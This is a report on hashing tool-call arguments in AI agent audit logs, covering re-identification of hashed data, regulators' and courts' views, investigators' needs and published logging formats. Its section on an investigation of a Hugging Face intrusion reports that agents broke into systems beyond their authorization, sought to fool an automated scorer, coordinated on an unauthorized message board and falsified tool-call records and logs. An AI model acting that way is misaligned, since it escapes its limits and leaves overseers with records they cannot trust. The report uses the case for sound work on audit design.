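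The experiment measured the accuracy lost by shortening the digests, but did not test how well the shortened digests resist an attempt to identify someone. The two are closely connected, because a low error rate makes the data as useful to a stalker as to a traffic planner. Suppose someone who knows the salt wants to find out whether a particular phone was among the 10,000. If it wasn't, its 20-bit code would still match one in the data about 1% of the time, so a match is strong evidence that the phone was there.

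Shortened digests look even less suitable for an audit trail. If an agent pays 300 suppliers, a 20-bit code will almost always be different for each of them, so it hides very little. To put about nine suppliers behind each code, the operator would have to cut the digest to 5 bits, or 32 codes, which is too few to verify a payee reliably. A wrong payee would pass the investigator's check by chance about once in 32 times, and an operator who wanted to falsify a payment could deliberately pick a false payee with the right code.

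### What carries over to tool arguments

None of these experiments used an agent's log, real or synthetic, so they did not measure how often hashed tool arguments can be recovered. A test on agent logs would need realistic arguments and whatever else the log shows in plain text. The results are still informative because many tool arguments are similar to the tested inputs.

Short codes are the clearest case. Reardon and colleagues mention that Facebook's tracking tool hashes a user's gender, recorded as "m" or "f", supposedly for privacy. Each letter always gives the same digest, so the digests are in effect longer names for the two letters. Hashing a currency code, a country or a yes-or-no decision by itself has the same weakness.

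Names of people and companies resemble those in the Australian demonstration, and an operator's customer or supplier list contains far fewer names to try than a national directory. The researchers tested phone numbers and email addresses, which agents also pass to tools. Card numbers are structured somewhat like MAC addresses, which reduces the number of guesses needed. The leading digits identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit that rules out nine candidates in ten. Amounts vary more, but someone guessing them would probably try round sums and standard subscription prices early.

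The tool name in an agent's record often shows whether the hashed value is a city, a person or a payment. That can narrow the search for the value, much as the manufacturer's name did for the trackers.

The tests above give no reason to think that guessing could recover a long piece of free text, such as an email of several paragraphs written by an agent. Nobody is likely to have the exact wording on a list, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated digest. Length alone doesn't protect a text, though. An agent may send every customer the same reminder with only the name changed, or run a fixed database query with one account number in it. Someone who knows the template only has to guess the part that changes.

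An argument object with several fields falls somewhere between a currency code and a free-form email in how hard it is to guess, since the guesser has to get every field right at once. Among the tested inputs, email addresses are perhaps the closest comparison, because they also combine several parts that are each predictable. The artificial addresses matched more than half of the brokers' digests, and the password researchers' guesses matched nearly all of them, so combining predictable parts gave little protection. A payment object could be easier to guess than an email address if the log shows some of its fields, or far harder if one field is a long random reference.

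## Hashed data sets released in practice and how regulators and courts treat them

In 2014, a software developer recovered the taxi and driver numbers that New York City had hashed before releasing a year of taxi records. In cases since then, regulators in the United States and Europe have generally refused to treat data as anonymous just because an organization replaced people's identities with hashes or codes. But the European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that coded data can be personal for an organization that can decode it without being personal for one that can't. The ruling matters to any operator that shares a hashed log with an outside auditor.

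### New York's taxi records

In March 2014, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission tweeted a chart of taxi activity. Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, asked for the data behind it. As Gotham Gazette reported in *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession*, the commission told him to file a freedom-of-information request and bring an unopened hard drive to its offices. He collected nearly 20 gigabytes of records within days and put them online that June.

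The files covered more than 173 million trips in 2013. Each record gave the time and place of pick-up and drop-off, the driver's license number and the medallion number, which identifies the taxi. The commission had replaced both numbers with unsalted MD5 digests, so each driver and taxi had the same code throughout. Analysts could follow a taxi through the day without knowing which one it was.

Vijay Pandurangan, who ran a software company, saw a comment online about a driver who seemed to be doing an incredible amount of business. The code for this driver turned out to be the MD5 digest of the character "0". Pandurangan put the busy driver down to an error in data collection, but he also realized that the commission had hashed the numbers directly. (An agent's log could easily contain similar giveaways, since software often sends a zero or an empty field when it has no real value.)

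The real numbers followed strict patterns. A license number had six digits, or seven if it began with a 5, and a medallion number had one of three arrangements of letters and digits, such as 5X55. Pandurangan counted about 3 million possible license numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers, which together amount to a little over 24 bits of uncertainty. (Gotham Gazette's total is 24 million instead of 22 million, which makes no practical difference.)

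Hashing all 22 million took less than two minutes. Replacing the hashes with the real numbers throughout the file took under an hour on about ten computers. Public sources linked license numbers to drivers' names, so Pandurangan concluded that anyone could identify the driver of every trip in less than two hours. They could also calculate a driver's gross income or infer where the driver lived.

The release also affected passengers, although their names had never been in the data, even in hashed form. The gossip site Gawker reported on celebrities' tips in *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip*. Once the taxi numbers were readable, anyone who knew which taxi a person had taken, and roughly when, could look up the destination and the fare. An agent's log similarly combines hashed values with unhashed times and amounts.

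The commission promised to improve its process, then stopped releasing the identifiers altogether. In NYU Wagner's *NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission Hackathon* (2016), an invitation to programmers, it acknowledged that the data was less useful without the identifiers and asked for help finding a safe way to bring them back. Pandurangan had already suggested either giving each number a random replacement and using it throughout, or encrypting each number with a secret key. Either method would have stopped people from guessing the numbers, as long as the replacement table or key stayed secret, and analysts could still have followed one driver's trips.

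### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against companies that deceive consumers, including about how they handle personal data. In 2012, its chief technologist, Ed Felten, wrote in a post that hashing does not make data anonymous. He gave the example of a Social Security number, which someone could recover from its digest by guessing in "less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee". FTC staff repeated the warning in July 2024 in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, adding that faster computers had cut the time to seconds.

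Most of the 2024 post concerns a different problem. A company can use a repeated digest to recognize a returning person without reversing the hash or learning who the person is. The FTC's example is Nomi, which tracked shoppers by the MAC addresses of their phones. Nomi hashed each address before storing it, but the FTC's 2015 complaint described the digest as "still a persistent unique identifier".

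Nomi settled charges that it had misled consumers about their choices for opting out of tracking, so hashing was part of the background and not the violation.

Hashing was more central to the case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had shared users' health data with Facebook, including hashed email addresses, and knew that Facebook would "undo the hashing". Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counseling and used the information to target advertisements. In July 2023 the FTC finalized an order banning BetterHelp from sharing sensitive health data for advertising.

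Perry and Watson write in *Federal Trade Commission Hashes Out Aggressive Interpretation of Data Anonymization* that it is unclear whether BetterHelp gave Facebook what it needed to decode the hashes or Facebook relied on other information, such as device identifiers. With an ordinary unsalted hash, Facebook would have needed neither, because it could have hashed its own users' email addresses and looked for matches. An outside auditor with a list of the operator's customers could identify them in a hashed log the same way.

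Perry and Watson also object to the FTC's standard, under which data is anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person. They consider this nearly impossible to meet and point out that US rules on health records accept a very small risk of re-identification. They warn that a company might truthfully call its data anonymous in Europe and have the FTC treat the same statement as deceptive.

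Their objection to such an absolute standard is reasonable, but it would not have helped BetterHelp. If Facebook could match the addresses as easily as the FTC alleged, the data would have failed even a much more lenient test. FTC staff note that secure hash functions have valid security uses, which presumably include detecting changes to a log. The risk for an operator comes from telling customers that a log of hashed names is anonymous.

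The 2024 post states the FTC staff's position and is not a regulation. Nomi and BetterHelp both settled, so in neither case did a court rule on whether the FTC is right about hashing.

### Personal data and pseudonyms in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that a person or organization is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information.

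The GDPR also defines pseudonymization as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organization must keep separately and protect. A keyed digest fits this definition well because the operator can do both with the key. An unkeyed digest of a name fits badly, since the only additional information a guesser needs is a list of likely names, such as a telephone directory, and the operator can't control access to that.

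Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote a joint paper on hashing in 2019. The paper presents hashing as a way to pseudonymize data. To call hashed data anonymous, an organization would have to analyze the risk of re-identification and remove any information that made it possible.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a similar position in its Guidelines 01/2025 on pseudonymization. The EDPB considers pseudonymized data to be personal if someone could use additional information to attribute it to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The January 2025 version was for public consultation. According to Inside Privacy's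 *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026), the EDPB was still working on the guidelines in February 2026 and had asked 115 participants from industry, universities and elsewhere how a recent court ruling affected the subject.

The EDPB discusses hashes more directly in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025), finalized in July 2026. It describes an arrangement that resembles a hashed audit trail, in which an organization puts a salted or keyed hash on the blockchain and keeps the original data and the salt or key elsewhere. The EDPB still considers the hash personal data. It adds that hashes without a salt or key are generally not enough to protect confidentiality on a public blockchain.

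Parts of these guidelines do not apply to a blockchain that a single organization runs for itself, and an operator's own hash chain is usually not a blockchain. But the EDPB's view of the hash doesn't seem to depend on the technology around it. The organization still has the original data and can connect it to the hash.

### EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice of the European Union complicated the EDPB's work with its September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, collapsed, the SRB collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. As William Fry explains in *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, the SRB kept the identifying information and Deloitte had no access to the key.

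The EDPS argued that the comments were personal data whoever held them, because the SRB could still link them to individuals. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* describes this as the view that data is personal if a key exists, however unlikely anyone is to use it. The court disagreed. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), it held that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymization effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.

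This did not free the SRB from its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that the duty arises when an organization collects the data, so the court assessed it from the SRB's perspective at that time. The SRB knew who had written each comment and therefore had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

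The ruling gives less support to bare digests than it may seem to, because Deloitte needed the SRB's key to connect a code with a name, whereas someone with a bare digest can find the name by guessing. In its draft, the EDPB lists pseudonyms that someone can "easily" reverse engineer among the simple cases where data is clearly not anonymous.

The draft also defines identification broadly, as distinguishing people from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices, and the company uses the codes to build profiles and choose advertisements. The company never receives a name, but the visitors are identifiable to it. The FTC made a similar point about Nomi, although the two authorities work under very different laws.

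For data that isn't clearly personal, the EDPB proposes three tests. The data should contain no combination of values unique to one person, no records that someone could link to information about the same person elsewhere, and nothing that supports a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that passes all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. An agent's record of a payment could easily fail the linkage test even if the payee's name is completely hidden, because the same amount and time may appear on the payee's bank statement.

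The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data to state that whether information is personal depends on the organization that holds it. This test is similar to the one in *EDPS v SRB*. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law.

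In a joint opinion in February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the proposal's new definition, which they said went beyond the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymized data stops being personal, as IAPP reported in *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal*.

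The member states' negotiators had deleted the test from their draft by May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, who was drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposed changing the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026).

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymization. The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, so the definition has not changed. Rejecting the amendment would not undo *EDPS v SRB* either, because the court was interpreting the existing definition.

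### Operators, auditors and agent logs

None of these cases involved an AI agent's log. New York gave its taxi data to a member of the public who put it online, and BetterHelp allegedly sent its hashes to a company with a commercial reason to match them. Agent logs usually stay inside an organization, where access controls limit who can try to guess the hashed values. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often someone would recover hashed arguments from an agent's log. They are also not a fair sample of hashed data, because a data set that nobody reversed would probably not have made the news or led to a complaint.

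Under the GDPR, a hashed log is still personal data for the operator, even if nobody else ever sees it. The operator normally has the original arguments in a payment system or customer database, so it can connect each digest with a person. The operator may keep the log, but it needs a legal basis and has to protect the data.

For anyone else who receives the log, the answer depends on their role and what they can find out. Applying the EDPB's draft to digests of customers' names gives roughly the following:

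| Who holds the log | Whose means of identification count | Likely status of the digests |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with the original arguments | The operator's | Personal data |
| An auditor who processes the log on the operator's behalf | The operator's | Personal data |
| An independent auditor with bare digests | The auditor's | Probably personal data, because names are easy to guess |
| An independent auditor with keyed digests and no access to the key | The auditor's | Possibly anonymous, if nothing else in the log identifies the customers |
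| A regulator with a legal power to obtain the original arguments | The regulator's | Personal data |

The auditor's independence matters because the EDPB does not want organizations to avoid the GDPR by outsourcing their work. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis and decides why and how the agency will use them. The records are therefore personal data for the agency too, even if the agency could not identify anyone by itself. The EDPB contrasts this with a hospital that gives coded patient records to a research institute, which does its own research without instructions. The institute can judge whether the records are personal data based on whether it could identify the patients itself.

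Many auditors probably fall between these examples. An operator may hire an auditor and define the job, while the auditor decides independently what to examine. How such an auditor is classified would depend on the facts, and the EDPB has not addressed agent logs specifically.

An independent auditor who holds keyed digests but not the key is closest to Deloitte's position. There is a serious argument that the log is anonymous for such an auditor, because the court rejected the idea that data is always personal if someone else holds the key. This argument also gives operators a legal reason to prefer keyed digests to unkeyed ones.

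The auditor's position can change during an investigation, though. To check a digest, the auditor must obtain the original value and either the key or the operator's help in recomputing the digest. The auditor then knows which customer the record concerns and can recognize that customer wherever the digest recurs.

An operator might have the auditor sign a contract that forbids re-identification. The EDPB accepts such clauses only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. The EDPB is also wary of arguments that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. An auditor who lacks the skill to reverse a hash but could easily hire someone who can counts as having the means to reverse it.

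The operator also has to consider theft. The EDPB includes rogue employees and cybercriminals among those whose means of identifying people may be relevant. In one of its examples, a media company wants to share data that nobody can decode without information on the company's servers. The data would be anonymous for the public authority meant to receive it. But the company's security is out of date, and criminals who intercepted the data could probably break into the servers too, so the data would not be anonymous for them. An operator that keeps its hashed log and its key on the same poorly protected system has a similar problem.

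An operator may have to tell customers that an outside auditor will receive its log, even if the log is anonymous to the auditor. The SRB had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, and an operator that collects names and account numbers directly from its customers can likewise identify the people whose data it shares.

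## What investigators need from an agent's log

Hashing the arguments in an agent's log limits what an auditor or a thief can learn from it, but also what an investigator can learn when something goes wrong. An investigator can use a digest to check whether the agent paid a particular supplier a particular sum, but it is nearly useless for finding out why the agent started paying unfamiliar suppliers.

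### Six questions

| Question | Data that can answer it | Use of a digest of the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action happen? | A record written after the tool replied, and the records of the system that received the request | Confirms the exact arguments, if someone can supply them |
| Who authorized it? | The identities of the agent and user, the policy in force, any human approval | Shows whether the approved and executed arguments match, if both records have one |
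| What did it touch? | Readable arguments and results, or the other system's records | Confirms a suspected target, but can't produce a list of targets |
| Did anyone alter the record? | The hash chain, signatures, and an outside copy of the latest digest | Detects changes to arguments stored elsewhere |
| Is anything missing? | A count of records kept outside the log, and a second record to compare | Matches entries, if both systems hash the same bytes |
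| Why did the agent act? | Its instructions, the material it read and its written reasoning | None |

Suppose a customer complains that an agent sent her refund to the wrong account. If she can supply the account number and the amount, the investigator can hash them and look for a match in the log. But if the payment tool also takes a reference text that she doesn't remember, the comparison fails, and the result doesn't show which argument was wrong.

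Other inquiries begin without a specific value to check. An investigator may want every payment above 10,000 pounds, or every database query that mentioned a certain customer. Digests don't allow either search, because similar values have unrelated digests and a name can't be detected from the digest of a longer text. Investigators might recover some of the arguments by hashing guesses and comparing the results, but a thief with a copy of the log could do the same.

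Sharif's format avoids this problem if the operator keeps the original arguments in a separate store. The investigation then depends on how long that store lasts and who can read it.

Investigators need different data to determine whether an agent had the authority to act. Sahu's receipts can name the agent and the user, but Sahu treats these names as the signer's claims unless an external identity system backs them up. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an Internet-Draft on recording whether a policy allowed a tool call, adds a digest of the policy files. An outsider can check which policy applied only if the issuer publishes those files and the hashing method.

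### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and which records they used. The case shows which records were useful to investigators with unusually full access, but it can't settle how much personal data a business should log, because the agents had no customers.

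The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. From the copy, the investigators reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

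OpenAI needed readable content even to choose the transcripts. It found about the first 285 by searching for terms connected with the intrusion, and most of the rest by searching for the message board's name. Neither search would have been possible if OpenAI had kept only a digest of each command.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. An agent with either motive might have downloaded the same private data sets, so a list of its actions would not have shown which motive it had.

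METR had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
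| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and often found the two motives hard to separate. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what influenced it.

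Some other findings seem firmer. The agents had worked out the answers they needed to submit, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not running one. In a log of hashed tool calls, an investigator would have seen a huge effort to get around an obstacle, but no sign that the obstacle was imaginary.

The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. An operator would want to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or understood them and carried on, because the remedies differ. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists closer monitoring of agents' written reasoning as a planned change.

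Keeping everything made the logs hard to review. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so METR delegated most of the reading to AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents missed data and made poor judgments, and the investigators noticed some of these errors only later. METR lists its reliance on the agents as a limitation of its findings.

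The investigators read the unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of verbatim reasoning, citing its intellectual property. To protect customers, a business could similarly let an investigator read the arguments under supervision but publish only conclusions.

### False records and actions that never happened

An intact log can still misreport what an agent did. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators noticed the mismatch because they could read both the command and its output. A hash of the displayed command would have been valid even though that command never ran.

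All the falsified calls METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledges that successful tampering might be invisible in a transcript.

Agents also edited log files in their own workspaces. The edits did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system recorded, and this supports Sharif's advice not to let an agent write its own log. The separate system still has to observe what actually runs. The falsified calls got into the transcripts because agents had interfered with the software that executed their commands.

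Signatures don't solve this problem. Sahu warns that anyone who controls the signing key can sign records of events that never happened, or re-sign an edited history. The time in a record also comes only from the signer's clock, unless an outside service supplies a timestamp.

An "allow" receipt in Farley's format means that a policy permitted a tool call. It doesn't prove that the tool ran or succeeded. Farley therefore calls for a second receipt, issued after the tool returns, wherever the operator needs evidence of execution. If the second receipt is missing, that doesn't prove that anyone blocked the action.

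Record 5 in Sharif's sample payment log gives the outcome as "success", but that is only what the payment tool reported. The bank might reject the transfer later, so an investigator needs the bank's records to establish that the money moved.

Investigators also can't learn everything from the system an agent acted on. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and found no unauthorized software change that had reached users. Dubach points out that the agents may still have been able to make changes, or may have accessed other things.

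### Missing records

Verifying a hash chain detects a record deleted from the middle, because the next link breaks, but not records deleted from the end. If someone removes records 5 and 6 from Sharif's six-record payment session, the first four still verify and appear to show an agent that approved a payment but never made it. The missing closing record might raise suspicion, but a crash would also leave the log without one.

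Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, because the record an operator most wants to hide is usually the latest. The remedy is a signed statement of the number of records and the last digest. Like the closing digest in Sharif's format, it helps only if the operator sends it somewhere they can't later rewrite it. Farley forbids a verifier to report that a log is complete without such a statement.

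An operator could also keep two internally consistent versions of a log and show them to different auditors. Farley's format can't detect this. The auditors would have to compare the versions they received or rely on a shared public log.

Chains and counts don't help with an action that nobody recorded. Sahu says his format can support the claim that a log has not been altered since it was written, but not the claim that it shows everything the agent did.

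The best check on omissions is a second record made by another person or system. METR could use the message board this way. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their early set of about 285 transcripts for the actions that had written them. They found those actions for only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied more transcripts.

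They repeated the test on the full set of 1,300 transcripts:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent or its script, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where an agent's workspace had reset.

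Digests would have allowed this comparison only if both systems had hashed the same data. An agent might write a message as part of a longer command, and the digest of the command would not match the digest of the message. If the operator arranges in advance for the agent's log and the payment service to record the same random transaction number, an investigator can match their entries without seeing a name or an account.

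Recording the time of each action is similarly easy. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated the times in between from tool outputs that happened to show the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were wrong by hours. The method depended on readable tool outputs, and a timestamp on every record would have made it unnecessary.

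### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI in recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. An agent that only pays invoices may fall outside this category.

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in use. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

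For other systems, Article 12 doesn't settle whether a log may hold digests in place of tool-call arguments. An operator could claim that a hashed tool call is a recorded event, but that claim would be weaker if the digest prevented anyone from identifying the risk the log is supposed to reveal.

Two other articles of the Act, 19 and 26(6), set the retention period. Under Article 19, the provider, which develops the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum under Article 26(6) for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both sources describe the Act as it was before the EU amended it in July 2026. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Article 19 makes an exception where other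 law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, twice the legal minimum.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, listed in Annex I

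A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Copies held by model providers

An operator that keeps only digests might hope to recover the arguments from the model's provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider has processed them in readable form because its model generated them.

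Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse of its API, the interface other software uses to call its models, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's standard terms that year were to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Some business customers could arrange zero data retention, under which the provider generally didn't store prompts and outputs after responding. Both companies made exceptions for legal obligations and misuse.

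Anthropic could keep content for up to two years if its systems flagged it as violating the usage policy, and the associated safety scores for up to seven. These records help investigators of suspected misuse, but an ordinary payment to the wrong supplier would probably not trigger a flag. Providers also change their terms. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who allowed it to train models on their chats, and kept the 30-day period for those who didn't. An operator that must answer questions about a payment six months later can't rely on the provider to still have a copy.

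Providers can find patterns across conversations, such as many accounts producing similar spam, without having staff read each one. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarize conversations, group similar ones and write a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions, and Clio leaves out groups that are too small to protect individuals. These descriptions can't establish what a particular agent did on a given afternoon, which most of the six questions require.

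### The cost of keeping readable content

An organization that keeps readable records may lose control over how long it keeps them. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API content that would normally have expired after 30 days. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI hadn't stored their content.

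OpenAI's duty to keep new chats indefinitely ended in September 2025, but the dispute over existing chats continued. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The users who wrote them were not parties to the case, and most had probably never considered that a newspaper's lawyers might read their conversations.

A company's records can also be sold when it fails. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The following month, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject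 to court approval, and that user data would be included, except for the accounts and data of people under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). A log of an agent's readable tool calls could be sold in the same way, with customers' names and payments in it.

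## How published logging formats and products treat tool arguments

Designers of agent logs disagree about whether hashing a tool argument protects it. Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of his format, but *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) forbids operators to record a user identifier even as a hash. Solace, a software company, leaves arguments out of its log. Zscaler, a security company, keeps them readable but removes values that look like passwords.

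This section draws on six Internet-Drafts, three product manuals and a set of monitoring conventions, which can't show how common these practices are. The drafts are individual proposals and may have few users or none. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) reports no known implementations by outsiders. Farley lists eleven pieces of related software, but seven come from Farley's own organization, ScopeBlind. Sahu reports that commercial software for macOS uses his format, but doesn't say how many customers it has. The product manuals describe how the makers intend their products to work, and customers may change the settings.

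### Readable arguments with secrets removed

Zscaler's MCP server lets an AI agent manage the company's cloud security services through the Model Context Protocol. Tool-call logging is off by default, according to Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*. When an operator turns it on, the server writes two lines for each call. One gives the tool name and the arguments, such as a search for locations with the name "HQ". The other gives the time taken and a short summary such as "15 items", or an error message if the call failed. The server never logs the full response.

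To keep secrets out, the server replaces an argument's value with a marker if the argument's name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". This rule covers `my_api_token`, but it would also hide the value of a harmless argument called `keyword`. Zscaler accepts such mistakes because it considers it better to redact too much than too little.

Redacting too little is the more serious risk. An argument called `passphrase` or `account_number` contains none of the five words, so its value would go into the log. So would a password typed into a description field, because the rule checks only argument names. Zscaler tells customers that hostnames, resource identifiers, location names and rule descriptions will stay readable. That seems reasonable for a tool that manages network security, since an investigator would probably want to search for those details. But a payment agent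 with the same five-word filter would log every payee's name and account number.

### Arguments left out

Solace Agent Mesh is a platform for running agents that pass work to one another. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* lists the fields an audit record may contain, which do not include tool arguments, prompts or model responses. Audit logging is on by default. After each tool call, the platform records the user, agent, tool, session and duration, and adds an error field if the call failed.

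Suppose an agent looks up a customer in a sales database. The log shows which employee the agent was working for and when it used the database, but not which customer it looked up. Solace suggests that a company can answer a GDPR access request, in which people ask what data an organization holds about them, by searching the log for a `userID`. This works for the employee, but the customer can't use it to find out who has looked at her record, because her name was never in the log.

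Solace stores no digest of the arguments, so a reader has nothing to test guesses against. The log still contains some personal data. The `userID` is typically an email address, employee number or similar identifier, and when someone shares a resource, the log includes the recipient's email address. The error field could also expose an argument, because programs often repeat the invalid value in an error message, as in "no account with number 12345678". Solace doesn't mention filtering these messages. Zscaler's log has the same weakness.

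Solace leaves retention and tamper protection to the customer's log storage system. The platform numbers its audit records, so a gap in the numbers would suggest a missing record, but it doesn't hash or seal them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has also left content out by default. In its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the chat history sent to a model is "Opt-In", meaning that monitoring software should record it only if the operator asks for it. That history can include tool arguments, as in the page's example of a weather tool. However, the page is out of date. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* links to a separate repository where the project now maintains the conventions, and the default there may be different.

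Farley's receipts record whether a policy allowed a tool call, and must not include raw prompts, tool arguments or API keys. But Farley also defines an optional field, `payload_digest`, for data too large to fit in a receipt, such as a tool's input or output. The field contains the data's SHA-256 digest, its size in bytes and, optionally, a preview of its first 256 characters.

A preview of a tool's input copies at least the beginning of its arguments. A transfer with an eight-digit account number, an amount and a currency takes only about 50 characters in JSON, so the preview would include all of it. Because the ban is absolute and the preview is optional, a careful developer would leave the preview out for tool inputs. Farley doesn't give this advice beside the field, where a developer is most likely to look. Even without the preview, someone trying to guess a name could use the byte count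 to rule out names of the wrong length.

Another of Farley's receipts covers spending decisions and must show the amount and currency in readable form, although both would normally be arguments of the payment tool. It hides the exact budget by reporting only whether the share used is "low" (less than 25%), "medium" (25 to 75%) or "high" (75 to 100%). An auditor can confirm that a purchase was within budget, and a seller who sees the receipt can't use the exact ceiling to set a higher price. Rounding like this protects a number without hashing, but it only works when a rough answer is enough.

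### Digests without a salt or key

Solace omits the arguments, but Sharif requires every record of a tool call to contain a digest of them, `parameters_hash`. Every record of a reply must contain a digest of the response. When one agent delegates work to another, the record includes a digest of the task description. Sharif also offers an optional `content_fingerprint`, a digest of the whole action, including any input, output and reasoning. An operator can use it to show that certain content existed, even after deleting the content.

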